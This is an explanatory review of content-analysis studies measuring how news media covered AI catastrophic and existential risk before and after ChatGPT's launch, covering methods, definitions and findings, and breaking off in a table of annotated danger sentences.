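# Content analyses of AI risk news coverage before and after ChatGPT

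## What do these studies measure, and which events do they bracket?

In a content analysis, researchers sort a large body of texts into categories by written rules and count how many fall into each. Since the 2010s, a growing number of researchers have applied this method to news about artificial intelligence (AI). Some of that news covers the claim that advanced AI could kill people on a huge scale, escape human control for good or end the human species. A number of AI researchers and company heads make this claim, and others reject it. The studies measure how common such stories are and how alarmed they sound. Many also examine whether reporting changed after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

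People who follow AI news disagree about what it contains. The press researcher Rasmus Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, reports that computer scientists privately complain that coverage is relentlessly negative and that journalists are obsessed with killer robots. He also cites the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who criticises journalists for emphasising extinction over discrimination and other present-day harms. Counting can help test both complaints because each is partly a claim about quantity.

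### From archive to number

Researchers choose outlets and dates, search an archive, filter the results, code the remaining articles, and count the codes. For example, in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) wanted the news that ordinary people see, so they started with a ranking of the 25 most visited English-language news sites and dropped those that require a subscription. This excluded The New York Times and The Washington Post and left 18 sites, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. They covered the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after it.

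The researchers ran three search terms on each of 18 sites, which returned 15,539 articles. They removed 132 articles in other languages, 4,827 duplicates or near-duplicates, and 4,525 articles that did not mention AI in their body text. This left a corpus of 6,055 articles, 5,846 of which mentioned AI by name.

Irrelevant articles are harder to remove than duplicates. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, searched for the names of language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and found that Google's "PaLM" also matches the word "palm". They then required the company's name to appear along with the model's, and this and other filters cut 38,199 articles to 24,827. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) found that their search also returned articles about Air India. They used a language model to list each article's three central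 topics and kept the article only if AI was one of them, which cut 48,201 articles to 8,924. In Sweden, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, judged 318 newspaper opinion pieces one by one and kept 74. One article that mentioned AI only in passing was about military and civilian research and named AI as one field in a list.

One team kept about 65% of the articles it collected, and another kept 19%. This difference affects every percentage that follows. A strict filter removes articles that mention AI only in passing, so the remaining catastrophe stories make up a larger share of the total.

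Coding means assigning each item to a category. The coder may be a trained academic, a paid online worker or a program, and follows written rules called a codebook. Where several people code the same items, researchers also check how far they agree beyond chance. An item can be a whole article or part of one. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) split thirty years of The New York Times into paragraphs and counted an article as voicing a concern if workers had tagged at least one paragraph with it. In their Swedish study, Bruinsma and colleagues counted a risk only if it belonged to the article's core argument. A long article about office software with one line on runaway machines would therefore count under Fast and Horvitz's rule but not under Bruinsma and colleagues' rule.

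### Volume, share, tone and frame

Volume is the number of articles of a given kind in a period. Share is that number divided by a stated total, the denominator. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose newspapers print 100 AI stories in one month, 5 of them about catastrophe, and 840 in a later month, 34 of them about catastrophe. The volume of catastrophe stories has risen nearly sevenfold, but their share of AI stories has fallen from 5% to 4%.

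In Ryazanov and colleagues' corpus, the number of sentences that describe AI as if it could think or speak rose from 190 before ChatGPT to 1,011 after it, but their share of the AI sentences fell from 3.22% to 2.33%.

A percentage also means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. Fast and Horvitz report AI articles as a percentage of everything the newspaper printed, and each hope or concern as a percentage of the AI articles. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to list the harms mentioned in articles from 27 countries. Existential risk appears in 7.24% of the articles that mention any harm, but makes up 3.45% of the harms listed. The share of articles would be lower if it were measured against all AI articles, including those that mention no harm.

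Tone, or sentiment, is how positive or negative an article's language is. Xian and colleagues, for example, sort articles into positive, neutral and negative. Tone is a poor measure of whether an article discusses catastrophic risk. A dry report on a scientific meeting about loss of control may score as neutral, and an angry column about a customer-service bot as negative. Fast and Horvitz had workers rate how optimistic or pessimistic each paragraph was about AI's future, on a five-point scale, because ordinary sentiment analysis does not capture that attitude. Tone also needs a baseline, since a newspaper whose coverage is negative in general will be negative about AI too. Piper and Pearman therefore drew a comparison set of 4,000 articles from the ones their filter had rejected.

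A frame is the angle from which an article presents its subject, including what the problem is, who is responsible, and what should happen next. The idea comes from sociology, where frames are the schemas people use to interpret the world and act in it (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026, *Method, Mind, and Morality*). For example, when the heads of AI companies sign a warning about extinction, one reporter may present it as experts raising an alarm and another as firms advertising the power of their products. The two articles may be equally dark in tone, but their frames differ. Anthis and colleagues cite a scheme by Gilardi and co-authors that sorts AI news into four narratives: existential risk, immediate societal risks, balanced risks, and effective accelerationism, the view that AI development should go faster.

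Ryazanov and colleagues count "semantic frames", which are the types of situation that words evoke within a sentence. These are a different thing, despite the similar name. For example, the verb "warn" evokes the frame Warning, which has slots for a Speaker and a Topic. A sentence about artists who warn against AI-generated images fills both slots, even though it has nothing to do with extinction.

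### Precision, recall and F1

All coders, human or machine, make errors, and three scores describe those errors. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 AI articles, 40 are about catastrophe. A program flags 50 articles, 30 of them correctly.

- **Precision** is the proportion of flagged items that are correct: 30 of 50, or 0.60.
- **Recall** is the proportion of the correct items that the program found: 30 of 40, or 0.75.
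- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.67 here.

F1 is useful for comparing tools, but it doesn't show whether a tool overcounts or undercounts. The number of articles a tool flags equals the true number times recall divided by precision, so this program flags 50 catastrophe articles where there are 40. Allaham and colleagues' model scored 0.75 for precision and 0.95 for recall on existential risk, in a test with 38 true cases. A tool with those scores flags about 127 cases for every 100 real ones.

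False alarms can also distort a trend, especially for a rare topic. Suppose an earlier batch of 1,000 articles held only 12 about catastrophe. If the program's error rates are the same in both batches, it finds 9 of the 12 and wrongly flags about 21 others, for a total of 30. The true number more than triples between the batches, from 12 to 40, but the program's count rises only from 30 to 50.

Researchers can trade one kind of error for the other. Fast and Horvitz gave each paragraph to three workers and had to decide how many votes should be enough. They checked this on a single concern, military uses of AI:

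| Votes required | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Fast and Horvitz required only one vote and accepted the false alarms because many of the concerns were rare. Loss of control, for example, came up only 231 times in thirty years. They call the perfect recall in the top row a proxy. The check covered only paragraphs that at least one worker had tagged, so it could not reveal a case that all three had missed.

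### What counts as catastrophe

In this comparison, catastrophic-risk coverage means news that raises the possibility of AI causing human extinction, mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Almost no codebook has a category that matches this definition exactly.

The nearest is the "existential risks" category in Allaham and colleagues' 27-country study, which covers human extinction and the collapse of civilisation. However, the paper's printed instructions for the language model give the label "existential_threats" a definition about unequal access to AI, apparently copied from another category. The model still found nearly all of the cases that the human coders had marked as existential, so either the researchers used different instructions from the printed ones, or the model relied on the label's name instead of its definition.

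Fast and Horvitz have a category for "loss of control", with Skynet from the *Terminator* films and *Ex Machina* as examples. They separate it from military uses and from a harmful "singularity", in which machines replace or kill people. Combining the three would include killer drones, which can kill people but don't threaten humanity's survival. Bruinsma and colleagues use "long-term risk" for both hypothetical scenarios and existential threats, a looser category because a hypothetical scenario can be quite mild.

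Other labels are even broader. Ryazanov and colleagues' group of danger-related frames includes crime, weapons and deception. Xian and colleagues have a topic called "regulation and security" but none for catastrophe.

The label "AI system safety, failures & limitations" is the most likely to mislead. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) takes it from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, and applies it to articles from six countries. The category includes AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, but also programs that are merely unreliable, programs whose decisions nobody can explain, and the welfare of AI systems. The use of AI to build weapons or cause mass harm goes under "malicious actors & misuse". Readers who take the "AI system safety" figure as the share of coverage about catastrophe will therefore include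 some stories about faulty chatbots and leave out some about bioweapons.

An article in which a biologist warns that AI could help a terrorist start a pandemic is catastrophic-risk coverage, because it raises the possibility of mass death. Under the 27-country codebook, it would probably count as "content safety", along with hate speech and sexual images. Under the six-country one, it would most likely count as misuse. No category on Fast and Horvitz's list fits it well, and the Swedish coders would have to decide whether the danger was concrete or hypothetical. Percentages from these studies can therefore differ a good deal even when the news coverage is the same.

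### The events and the windows

Researchers usually read their counts against a handful of dates.

- **2014:** The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that a machine far more intelligent than people could escape their control and destroy them.
- **From late 2014:** The entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned in public that AI could threaten humanity's existence.
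- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI launched ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the "pause letter", which asked for a six-month halt in training the most powerful AI systems.
- **30 May 2023:** The nonprofit Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence "extinction statement" calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, with signatories who included, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
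- **September 2026:** The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to AI risk surged, as the Center for AI Safety noted in its newsletter that month.

Each corpus takes in only some of these events.

| Study | Material | Window | Events inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | The New York Times | January 1986 to May 2016 | 2014 warnings |
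| Bruinsma and colleagues | 74 Swedish opinion pieces | January 2000 to October 2023 | 2014 warnings, ChatGPT, pause letter, extinction statement |
| Xian and colleagues | 24,827 articles on generative AI | January 2018 to November 2023 | ChatGPT, pause letter, extinction statement |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 articles from 18 open websites | 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023 | ChatGPT, pause letter, two days of the extinction statement |
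| Allaham and colleagues, both studies | Articles from 27 and from 6 countries | January 2022 to October 2024 | ChatGPT, pause letter, extinction statement |
| Piper and Pearman | 8,924 AI articles from four regions | January 2022 to September 2024 | ChatGPT, pause letter, extinction statement |

Ryazanov and colleagues have the neatest before-and-after design of the group, covering one year that ends the day after the extinction statement. The half after ChatGPT's release also includes the pause letter, so a difference between the halves could come from the chatbot, the letter or something else that spring. Ryazanov and colleagues say they do not establish a cause. Only the Swedish corpus spans the warnings of 2014 through those of 2023, and it consists of 74 opinion pieces. None of the six study periods extends to September 2026.

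## How did the news cover AI catastrophe before ChatGPT?

Before ChatGPT, catastrophe was a small part of AI news. Most articles were about products, companies and research, and they were more often favourable than hostile. Stories about losing control of AI became more common over the decades, but so did AI stories of every kind. The famous warnings of 2014 and 2015 came during that growth, so it is hard to tell how much the warnings affected coverage.

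### Thirty years of The New York Times

Fast and Horvitz have the longest usable record. They downloaded everything The New York Times published from January 1986 to May 2016, more than 3 million articles, and pulled out the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Paid workers then labeled these paragraphs, a little over 8,000 in total.

AI coverage shrank after 1987, at the start of an "AI winter", a period when enthusiasm for the field collapsed. It reached its lowest point in 1995 and began rising sharply in late 2009. Fast and Horvitz calculated that the share of the newspaper's articles that discussed AI more than quadrupled between 2009 and 2016. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years.

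The share of AI articles that mentioned a fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study, but the counts were small. The study found 231 mentions in thirty years, which is fewer than eight a year and less than 3% of the paragraphs. With so few cases, a handful of extra articles can change a year's percentage substantially.

The figure of 231 is also uncertain. The one-vote rule let in false positives, and we don't know how many there were for loss of control because Fast and Horvitz checked only the military label. The count could also have missed some paragraphs, since a worker might have labeled one about machines wiping out humanity as a harmful "singularity" without marking loss of control.

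The rise is probably still real, since random mislabelling tends to flatten a rise rather than create one. Fast and Horvitz also trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015, where mentions of losing control followed a similar trend. This is only modest support, because the program would have picked up the workers' labelling mistakes.

The newspaper's subject tags most closely associated with AI articles in 2010–2015 included "doomsday", along with "driverless vehicles", "start-ups" and "e-learning". But a tag needed only two AI articles to qualify for the list, so two doomsday stories could have put it there.

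### Business, products and prejudice

The New York Times may not be typical. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, searched five US dailies for "artificial intelligence" from January 2009 to mid-September 2018. They report finding 2,485 articles, although their counts for the five newspapers add up to 2,211. They drew a sample of 399 from these, in proportion to the number of articles from each newspaper and each year. The New York Times supplied well over half of the articles, while the New York Post, the only tabloid, supplied 14.

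Coders gave each article in the sample one main topic. Business and economy was the most common, with 143 articles, followed by science and technology with 96 and politics and policy with 49. "Threats" was the main topic of 34 articles, or 8.5% of the sample.

Chuan and colleagues do not define the category, so it is unclear how many of those 34 articles were about catastrophe. The category is also slightly odd, because the coders found no discussion of any risk in four of the articles whose main topic was threats. A separate list of risks is more helpful, since it includes "threat to human existence". The coders rated how specifically an article discussed each risk on a three-point scale. Job losses, privacy and misuse scored relatively high, while the threat to human existence and AI as a "runaway train" scored low. So when newspapers mentioned the end of humanity, they tended to give little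 detail about how it might happen.

Chuan and colleagues report benefits in 211 articles and risks in 190. But they also sort all 399 articles into four groups (risks only, benefits only, both, neither), and those groups add up to 195 articles with benefits and 188 with risks, which is nearly equal. Other researchers often cite the study as evidence that the American press stressed the benefits of AI over its risks, but the case for favourable coverage in these newspapers rests more on the dominance of business stories than on benefits clearly appearing in more articles than risks.

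British coverage had an even stronger commercial slant. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream UK outlets and found that nearly 60% of the articles centred on industry products, announcements or initiatives. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), gives examples ranging from running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation. Nielsen says that 33% of the sources in the coverage were from industry, nearly twice the share from academia.

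Brennen and colleagues did not measure coverage of catastrophe, but they found that journalists often presented AI as a competent answer to public problems of all kinds, from cancer to coffee delivery, and rarely asked whether it was the best one. In a companion analysis, they argued that such reporting taught readers to expect technologies that could solve almost anything. Readers were therefore hearing a lot about very powerful AI, but mostly about its potential benefits.

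For *Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility*, Brantner and Saurwein (2021) collected 45,034 Austrian news reports from 1991 to 2018 that mentioned automation, robots, algorithms or AI. Coverage grew over the period. Its tone was optimistic overall, which matches what Garvey and Maskal found for AI news in the United States.

Of the four technologies, algorithms were the most likely to be covered in terms of their risks. Articles about robots were the least likely to discuss risks and were also the most positive. This fits poorly with the idea that Austrian journalists were fixated on killer robots. It isn't a decisive test, because reports about factory arms and robot vacuum cleaners could easily outnumber the frightening ones.

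One would expect AI catastrophe to be most prominent in articles about the ethics of AI. Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević (2020), in *AI in the headlines*, searched a news database in October 2018 for English-language items published since the start of 2013, and kept 254 after removing duplicates and irrelevant results. More than half were from 2018. They coded 173 as balanced or neutral in tone, 55 as critical and 26 as enthusiastic.

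An article could raise several ethical issues. These are some of the most common:

| Issue | Articles (of 254) |
|---|---|
| Prejudice | 57 |
| Privacy and data protection | 55 |
| Transparency | 45 |
| Job losses and economic impact | 39 |
| Weaponisation | 29 |
| Safety | 19 |

When articles did discuss life and death, they were usually about military AI. Ouchchy and colleagues contrast this with films and television, which often sensationalise the dangers. They group some issues under "control of AI" but give no separate figure for it.

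Ouchchy and colleagues also collected articles in a way that made coverage of catastrophe harder to find. Their search required a term for AI to appear within two words of a word such as "ethics" or "moral". It would have missed a report headlined "AI could end the human race, says Hawking" unless the text included a phrase like "AI ethics". They also removed articles about fictional content, which presumably excluded many that discuss the *Terminator* films. In the ethics articles that remained, biased software came up about three times as often as safety, but the data don't measure how often the press wrote about extinction in other contexts.

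### What did the warnings of 2014–2018 change?

The best guide to how the warnings reached British readers is a blog post by Brigitte Nerlich of the University of Nottingham, *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (2023). Nerlich searched the Nexis news database for articles that contained "existential risk" together with AI, then read the British ones year by year.

The phrase was in the press before 2014. In 2012 the astronomer Martin Rees and two colleagues set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which some tabloids called the centre for Terminator studies. In May 2014, prompted by the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in The Independent that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake. Elon Musk tweeted the same year that AI was "potentially more dangerous than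 nukes". From 2015 on, his name appeared more often in Nerlich's articles, alongside those of Rees and Nick Bostrom.

In 2015 Hawking and more than 1,000 other signatories also called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and in 2017 Musk and 115 other specialists made a similar appeal. These weapons are a separate issue from superintelligence, but newspapers mixed the two. The Guardian's report on the 2017 appeal, for example, also mentioned that Musk considered AI humanity's biggest existential threat. The label "killer robot" fits both topics, which complicates any count of such stories, and none of the studies described here includes one. The nearest are Fast and Horvitz's category for military uses and Ouchchy and colleagues' 30 articles that mentioned autonomous weapons, but neither isolates stories about machines turning on humanity.

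On 8 June 2023, Nerlich searched for coverage of existential risk and found more than 2,000 English-language articles since 2005. About 200 were in UK newspapers, the earliest from 2007. The UK total includes the spring of 2023, when the subject was widely covered, so the number from before ChatGPT must be lower. Even if all 200 had appeared before ChatGPT, that would be only about a dozen a year across all UK newspapers.

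This almost certainly understates the coverage. Musk's favourite phrase was "existential threat", and Hawking said that AI "could spell the end of the human race". The search would miss an article that quoted either of them without using the words "existential risk". It also produces false matches, because the Cambridge centre has "existential risk" in its name. A report in which one of the centre's researchers discussed supervolcanoes would count if it also mentioned AI. The missed articles probably outnumber the false matches, but nobody has checked.

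Nerlich dates the upturn in English-language articles to around 2017, though in her chart's caption she puts it after 2018. Both dates are at least two years after the best-known warnings. If those warnings had set off a lasting wave of articles about existential risk, it should have been visible in her data in 2015.

And something else was growing by 2017, namely AI news in general. Chuan and colleagues do not list the size of their sample for each year, but one can work it out from the percentages they report:

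| Year | Articles in the sample |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 4 |
| 2010 | 6 |
| 2011 | 6 |
| 2012 | 9 |
| 2013 | 8 |
| 2014 | 10 |
| 2015 | 24 |
| 2016 | 67 |
| 2017 | 123 |
| 2018 (to mid-September) | 142 |

The sample was proportional to output, so these numbers track the amount of AI news in the five newspapers, which grew about twelvefold between 2014 and 2017. If extinction articles had stayed a constant share of AI news, they would also have grown about twelvefold, even without any influence from Hawking or Musk. Nerlich did not calculate that share, and she does not claim that her post is more than a first look.

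Chuan and colleagues report that the share of articles touching on threats reached a new high in 2018, but the table also shows that their sample is far too small to reveal a change around the time of the warnings. It has only eight articles from 2013 and ten from 2014, so one article more or less would shift the share for either year by ten percentage points or more.

Fast and Horvitz come closest to the right measure, a yearly share for loss of control that runs from well before 2014 to just after it, but they did not test whether the trend changed after the warnings. Their examples give mixed evidence on whether the warnings had an effect. A 2009 article describes computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control, so the newspaper was covering the fear five years before Hawking's piece. A 2015 article explains why "Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking"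 were worried, so the newspaper did cover the warnings, which may have added to the count of concerns.

Other events also prompted news coverage of AI in these years. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and the match made the front page of The New York Times. *Anthropomorphizing AlphaGo*, a comparison of Chinese and American coverage, found the Chinese press more likely to present the program as non-threatening. A yearly count of alarming AI stories would therefore mix reactions to AlphaGo with reactions to Musk. Ouchchy and colleagues mention that a fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla running on Autopilot and the scandal over the data firm Cambridge Analytica also drew critical attention to AI.

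In Brennen and colleagues' study, 12% of the UK articles referred to Musk, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. That is a large share for one person, but some of those articles may have mentioned him because he ran a car company that used AI or because he had helped found OpenAI. At most 12% of the articles could have reported his warnings about AI, and the actual share may have been much lower.

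No study isolates the effect of the 2014–2018 warnings on the news. That would require tracking the monthly share of AI articles that were about extinction or loss of control, starting a year or two before May 2014. A jump within weeks of a warning, rather than a slow climb, would be good evidence of an effect. The existing evidence best supports the view that Hawking, Musk and Bostrom gave journalists names and quotations for a story they were already telling occasionally. There is no good evidence that their warnings made it a larger part of AI news.

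### Favourable coverage and killer robots

Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors reviewed 30 of these studies in a survey published in 2023. According to Nielsen's summary, most of the research found a strong increase in the volume of reporting, along with "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". He compares these findings with complaints from computer scientists that the coverage was relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots. One of them, Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University, told The Guardian it was "sensationalised crap".

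Bad news was only part of the coverage of AI before ChatGPT. In The New York Times, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Most UK articles were about industry products and initiatives, and even articles about ethics were usually not critical in tone.

The complaint about killer robots is harder to dismiss, because a theme with a small share of coverage can still appear often enough to be hard to avoid. Threats were the main topic of 8.5% of the articles in Chuan and colleagues' sample. Their five newspapers printed roughly 880 AI articles in the first eight and a half months of 2018, so if that share was the same every year, about 75 of those articles were mainly about threats, or two a week. Not all of them would have been about killer robots, but a computer scientist who followed the news could have seen a new article about AI threats every few days, and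 would probably have remembered it better than a report on a start-up's funding.

Pictures could widen the gap between the two impressions. Nielsen acknowledges that some articles about AI came with a still of a killer robot from one of the *Terminator* films. The studies here coded only the text, so a sober article about a hospital scanner would count as positive even with such a picture above it. The researcher who built the scanner might well remember only the picture.

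The choice of newspapers probably affected the findings too. Fast and Horvitz used a single broadsheet, and Chuan and colleagues had only 14 articles from the New York Post, a tabloid. If the wildest stories ran in tabloids and on websites, these two studies would largely have missed them. The tabloids' nickname for the Cambridge centre suggests that at least some of them were keen to cover the subject.

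Finally, sensational coverage can be favourable. Lipton also spoke of an "AI misinformation epidemic", and an article that exaggerates what a program can do is misinformation whether its tone is enthusiastic or fearful. Brennen and colleagues, whose evidence is mostly of favourable coverage, also complained about exaggeration.

Both descriptions can therefore be true if "obsessed" means "kept coming back to it" rather than "wrote mainly about it". Nielsen agrees with the research, and he is right about the coverage as a whole. Finding out how much the computer scientists were exaggerating would require a count of killer-robot stories and pictures, including those in tabloids.

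### The year before the boom

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, offer the closest look at the news just before ChatGPT. They analyzed 208 articles with AI in the title or first paragraph, published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Nearly half came from The Wall Street Journal. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, including whether it gave more weight to AI's benefits or its drawbacks.

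Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%, but that lead depends on how many articles came from each newspaper. Benefits led by 58% to 27% in The Wall Street Journal, while costs led slightly in The New York Times and by a wide margin in The Washington Post. With equal numbers of articles from each newspaper, benefits and costs would have been almost level.

Emphasis on benefits also varied with whom the journalist cited. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those that cited only people without such a stake or cited nobody. People from companies appeared in 155 of the 208 articles, and activists appeared in eight.

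The most common complaint about AI was that the technology had shortcomings, which came up in 53% of the articles. Questions of power and regulation came up in 27%, and bias and inequality in 25%. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses. Vicsek and colleagues say the threat to humanity's existence appeared in "a few articles". They don't give a number, but the threat isn't on their list of problems that appeared in at least 5% of the articles. If the students coded it as a separate type, it came up in ten articles at most.

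A broader category on the list, "unforeseen risk, or run-away train", accounted for 9%, or about 19 articles. Some of these may have been about a lasting loss of human control, and others about much smaller surprises. The share of articles about catastrophic risk is therefore uncertain, but it was clearly low.

Gloomy passages were rare but could be vivid. In June 2022, a Washington Post columnist wrote that if a Google AI system were truly alive, humans might have created "something we cannot govern". Such language was unusual even in the Post, the most critical of the three newspapers. Words like "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were almost absent, and the few articles that used them tended to treat them as hype. Nine articles in ten were mainly about the present. Disappointment with AI, as in a piece on the faded ambitions of IBM's Watson, was more common than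 grand promises.

That mood may help explain why these newspapers so rarely mentioned catastrophe. Most arguments for extinction risk begin with the claim that AI will become extremely capable, and the newspapers' coverage in 2021–22 mostly lowered expectations of AI. However, this evidence is limited to three elite newspapers in one year, and nobody has coded tabloids or television for the same months in comparable detail.

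Vicsek and colleagues also counted all articles in the same three newspapers from 2010 to 2024 that the ProQuest database lists under AI as a main subject. There were very few until 2015. The number climbed from about 2016, peaked in 2019, then fell and had not recovered by the summer of 2022. Fast and Horvitz found that AI coverage took off in late 2009, but this count shows no such rise in the early 2010s, most likely because Fast and Horvitz also included articles that mentioned AI only in passing.

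The dip after 2019 affects every comparison with the period after ChatGPT. Ryazanov and colleagues, for instance, start their count at the end of May 2022, when AI coverage was low, so part of the growth they measure may be a recovery to earlier levels. The base for catastrophe stories was even lower. A major newspaper ran only a few a year, so a few dozen more would multiply the number by ten.

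## Did AI news become more alarmed after ChatGPT was launched?

AI news became more alarmed on the most visited English-language news sites after ChatGPT was launched. Words for risk and warning made up a larger share of AI coverage in the six months after the launch than in the six months before, and when journalists wrote about danger, they were about twice as likely to present AI as its source. Sentences about threats to humanity's existence probably became more common too, but the evidence is only a few dozen sentences. Studies of the Dutch press, and of American outlets in the first month after the launch, found no clear shift toward more negative coverage. The findings differ mostly because the teams measured different things.

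### The growth in AI news

Ryazanov and colleagues made the most direct comparison. Their collection averages 132 AI articles a month before ChatGPT's launch and 842 after it. That is a sixfold rise, although they call it tenfold in their abstract. The monthly averages are more believable, because six months at each rate add up to almost exactly the 5,846 articles in the collection.

The growth was very uneven. BuzzFeed published about three times as many AI articles as before, and the five Indian sites about ten times as many. Fox News had barely covered the subject: only 1% of its articles in the collection date from before the launch. (Some of this growth may be artificial, since the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages.)

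After the launch, half to three quarters of the AI articles on most of the sites mentioned ChatGPT. The rest didn't, so the chatbot seems to have drawn attention to AI in general as well as to itself.

### Counting danger with semantic frames

To see how journalists wrote about AI, Ryazanov and colleagues extracted the 49,120 sentences that mentioned it and ran them through LOME, a program that labels the semantic frames in each sentence. LOME was trained on FrameNet, a database in which linguists have catalogued these frames, which are types of situation and the roles in them.

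According to one sentence in the collection, The New York Times reported a "code red" at Google over ChatGPT's threat to the company's search business. LOME links the word "reported" to the frame Statement, with The New York Times as the Speaker and the news about Google as the Message. Other words in a sentence can also evoke frames, so the average sentence received eight or nine labels, for a total of 420,155.

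The researchers then chose 19 frames related to danger, crime, weapons or deception. These made up 1.76% of all frames before the launch and 2.19% after it, a rise of about a quarter. The number of danger frames grew much more, from 861 to 8,146. Ryazanov and colleagues point out that someone who read only AI news would have seen somewhat more danger in it, while someone who read the news in general would have come across AI dangers far more often.

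The frames did not all move together:

| Frame | Before | After | Change in share of all frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 37 | 845 | × 3.0 |
| Risky situation | 116 | 1,644 | × 1.9 |
| Being at risk | 110 | 1,156 | × 1.4 |
| Killing | 45 | 430 | × 1.3 (could be chance) |
| Catastrophe | 65 | 442 | × 0.9 (could be chance) |
| Predicament | 98 | 452 | × 0.6 |
| All 19 danger frames | 861 | 8,146 | × 1.25 |

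The top three rows account for the entire rise. The other 16 frames made up 1.2% of the total both before and after the launch. So journalists wrote more about risks and warnings, but the language of killing, weapons and disaster did not generally become more common.

The Catastrophe frame's share fell slightly. The frame covers accidents and misfortunes of any size, so the drop is only weak evidence about whether stories about human extinction became more or less common.

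The Warning frame is easier to interpret, because it almost always comes from some form of the verb "to warn". AI was part of the message in 47% of cases, part of the topic in 30%, and part of the description of the speaker in 18%, as in "an AI researcher warned". Journalists were also quoting people more in general, since the share of the Statement frame rose by 38%, but that can explain only a small part of the threefold rise in warnings.

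The two risk frames are less reliable signs of alarm. The words that trigger them include "safe" as well as "risk" and "harm", so a company's assurance that its chatbot is safe can count as a risk frame. "Risky situation" grew faster than "Being at risk", which requires the sentence to name what is in danger. Ryazanov and colleagues take this as a hint that journalists were increasingly writing about AI risk without specifying who or what was at risk.

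### More articles with danger in them, or just longer articles?

The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% after it. Part of this increase came from articles mentioning AI in more sentences, about 8.6 per article compared with about 7.5 before. An article with more AI sentences has more chances to include a word like "risk", even if its author is no more worried.

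To estimate how much this matters, suppose that every AI sentence has the same probability *p* of containing a danger frame, regardless of the sentences around it. An article with *n* AI sentences then has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of containing no danger frame. Before the launch, 62.3% of articles had none, which with *n* = 7.5 gives a *p* of about 6%. If *p* stays the same and *n* rises to 8.6, the share of articles with a danger frame rises from 37.7% to about 42%. On this estimate, the extra sentences alone explain about four of the seven percentage points.

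That is probably an overestimate, because danger frames tend to cluster. The 861 frames from before the launch were in about 300 articles, or nearly three per article, as one would expect if an article about fraud mentions it repeatedly. Clustering reduces the effect of extra sentences, since many of them are in articles that already have a danger frame. The negative binomial distribution, a standard model for clustered counts, gives about 40% instead of 42%. So the extra sentences explain between 30% and 60% of the rise.

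The rise from 1.76% to 2.19% doesn't have this problem, because a longer article adds frames of every kind to the total. It is the better figure to cite, though it is harder to picture.

### When was AI itself the danger?

A sentence about a program that detects fraud may contain the same frames as one about a program that commits it, so frames don't show whether AI is a threat or a protection. To find out, two annotators, one with a background in computer science and the other in social science, each read 200 randomly chosen danger sentences from before the launch and 200 from after it. They decided whether AI was the source of the danger, a defence against it, or neither.

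The first annotator judged AI to be the source of danger in 35% of the sentences from before the launch and 64% of those from after it, and the second did so in 31% and 67.5%. They agreed on about 80% of the sentences. The increase is the largest change in the study and far too large to be explained by sampling error. However, the annotators could hardly have been blind to the period, because any sentence that named ChatGPT had to come from after the launch.

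These percentages are shares of the sentences that contained a danger frame, not of all AI coverage. About 15% of AI sentences contained such a frame before the launch and 19% after, or fewer if some sentences contained two. Multiplying these figures by the annotators' percentages gives a rough upper limit for the sentences that presented AI as dangerous, about 5% before and 12% after, though this leaves out danger that journalists expressed without using those frames. The share more than doubled, but most sentences about AI still didn't present it as a danger.

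The annotators also sorted the sentences by type of danger, and an appendix to the paper gives the counts. Each cell below shows the first annotator's count, then the second's, out of 200 sentences.

| Type of sentence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, such as extinction | 23, 21 | 33, 35 |
| Broad or unspecified danger from AI | 26, 32 | 56, 61 |
| Crime and cheating | 9, 4 | 17, 16 |
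| Jobs | 6, 5 | 11, 16 |
| Specific reported cases | 6, 0 | 11, 7 |
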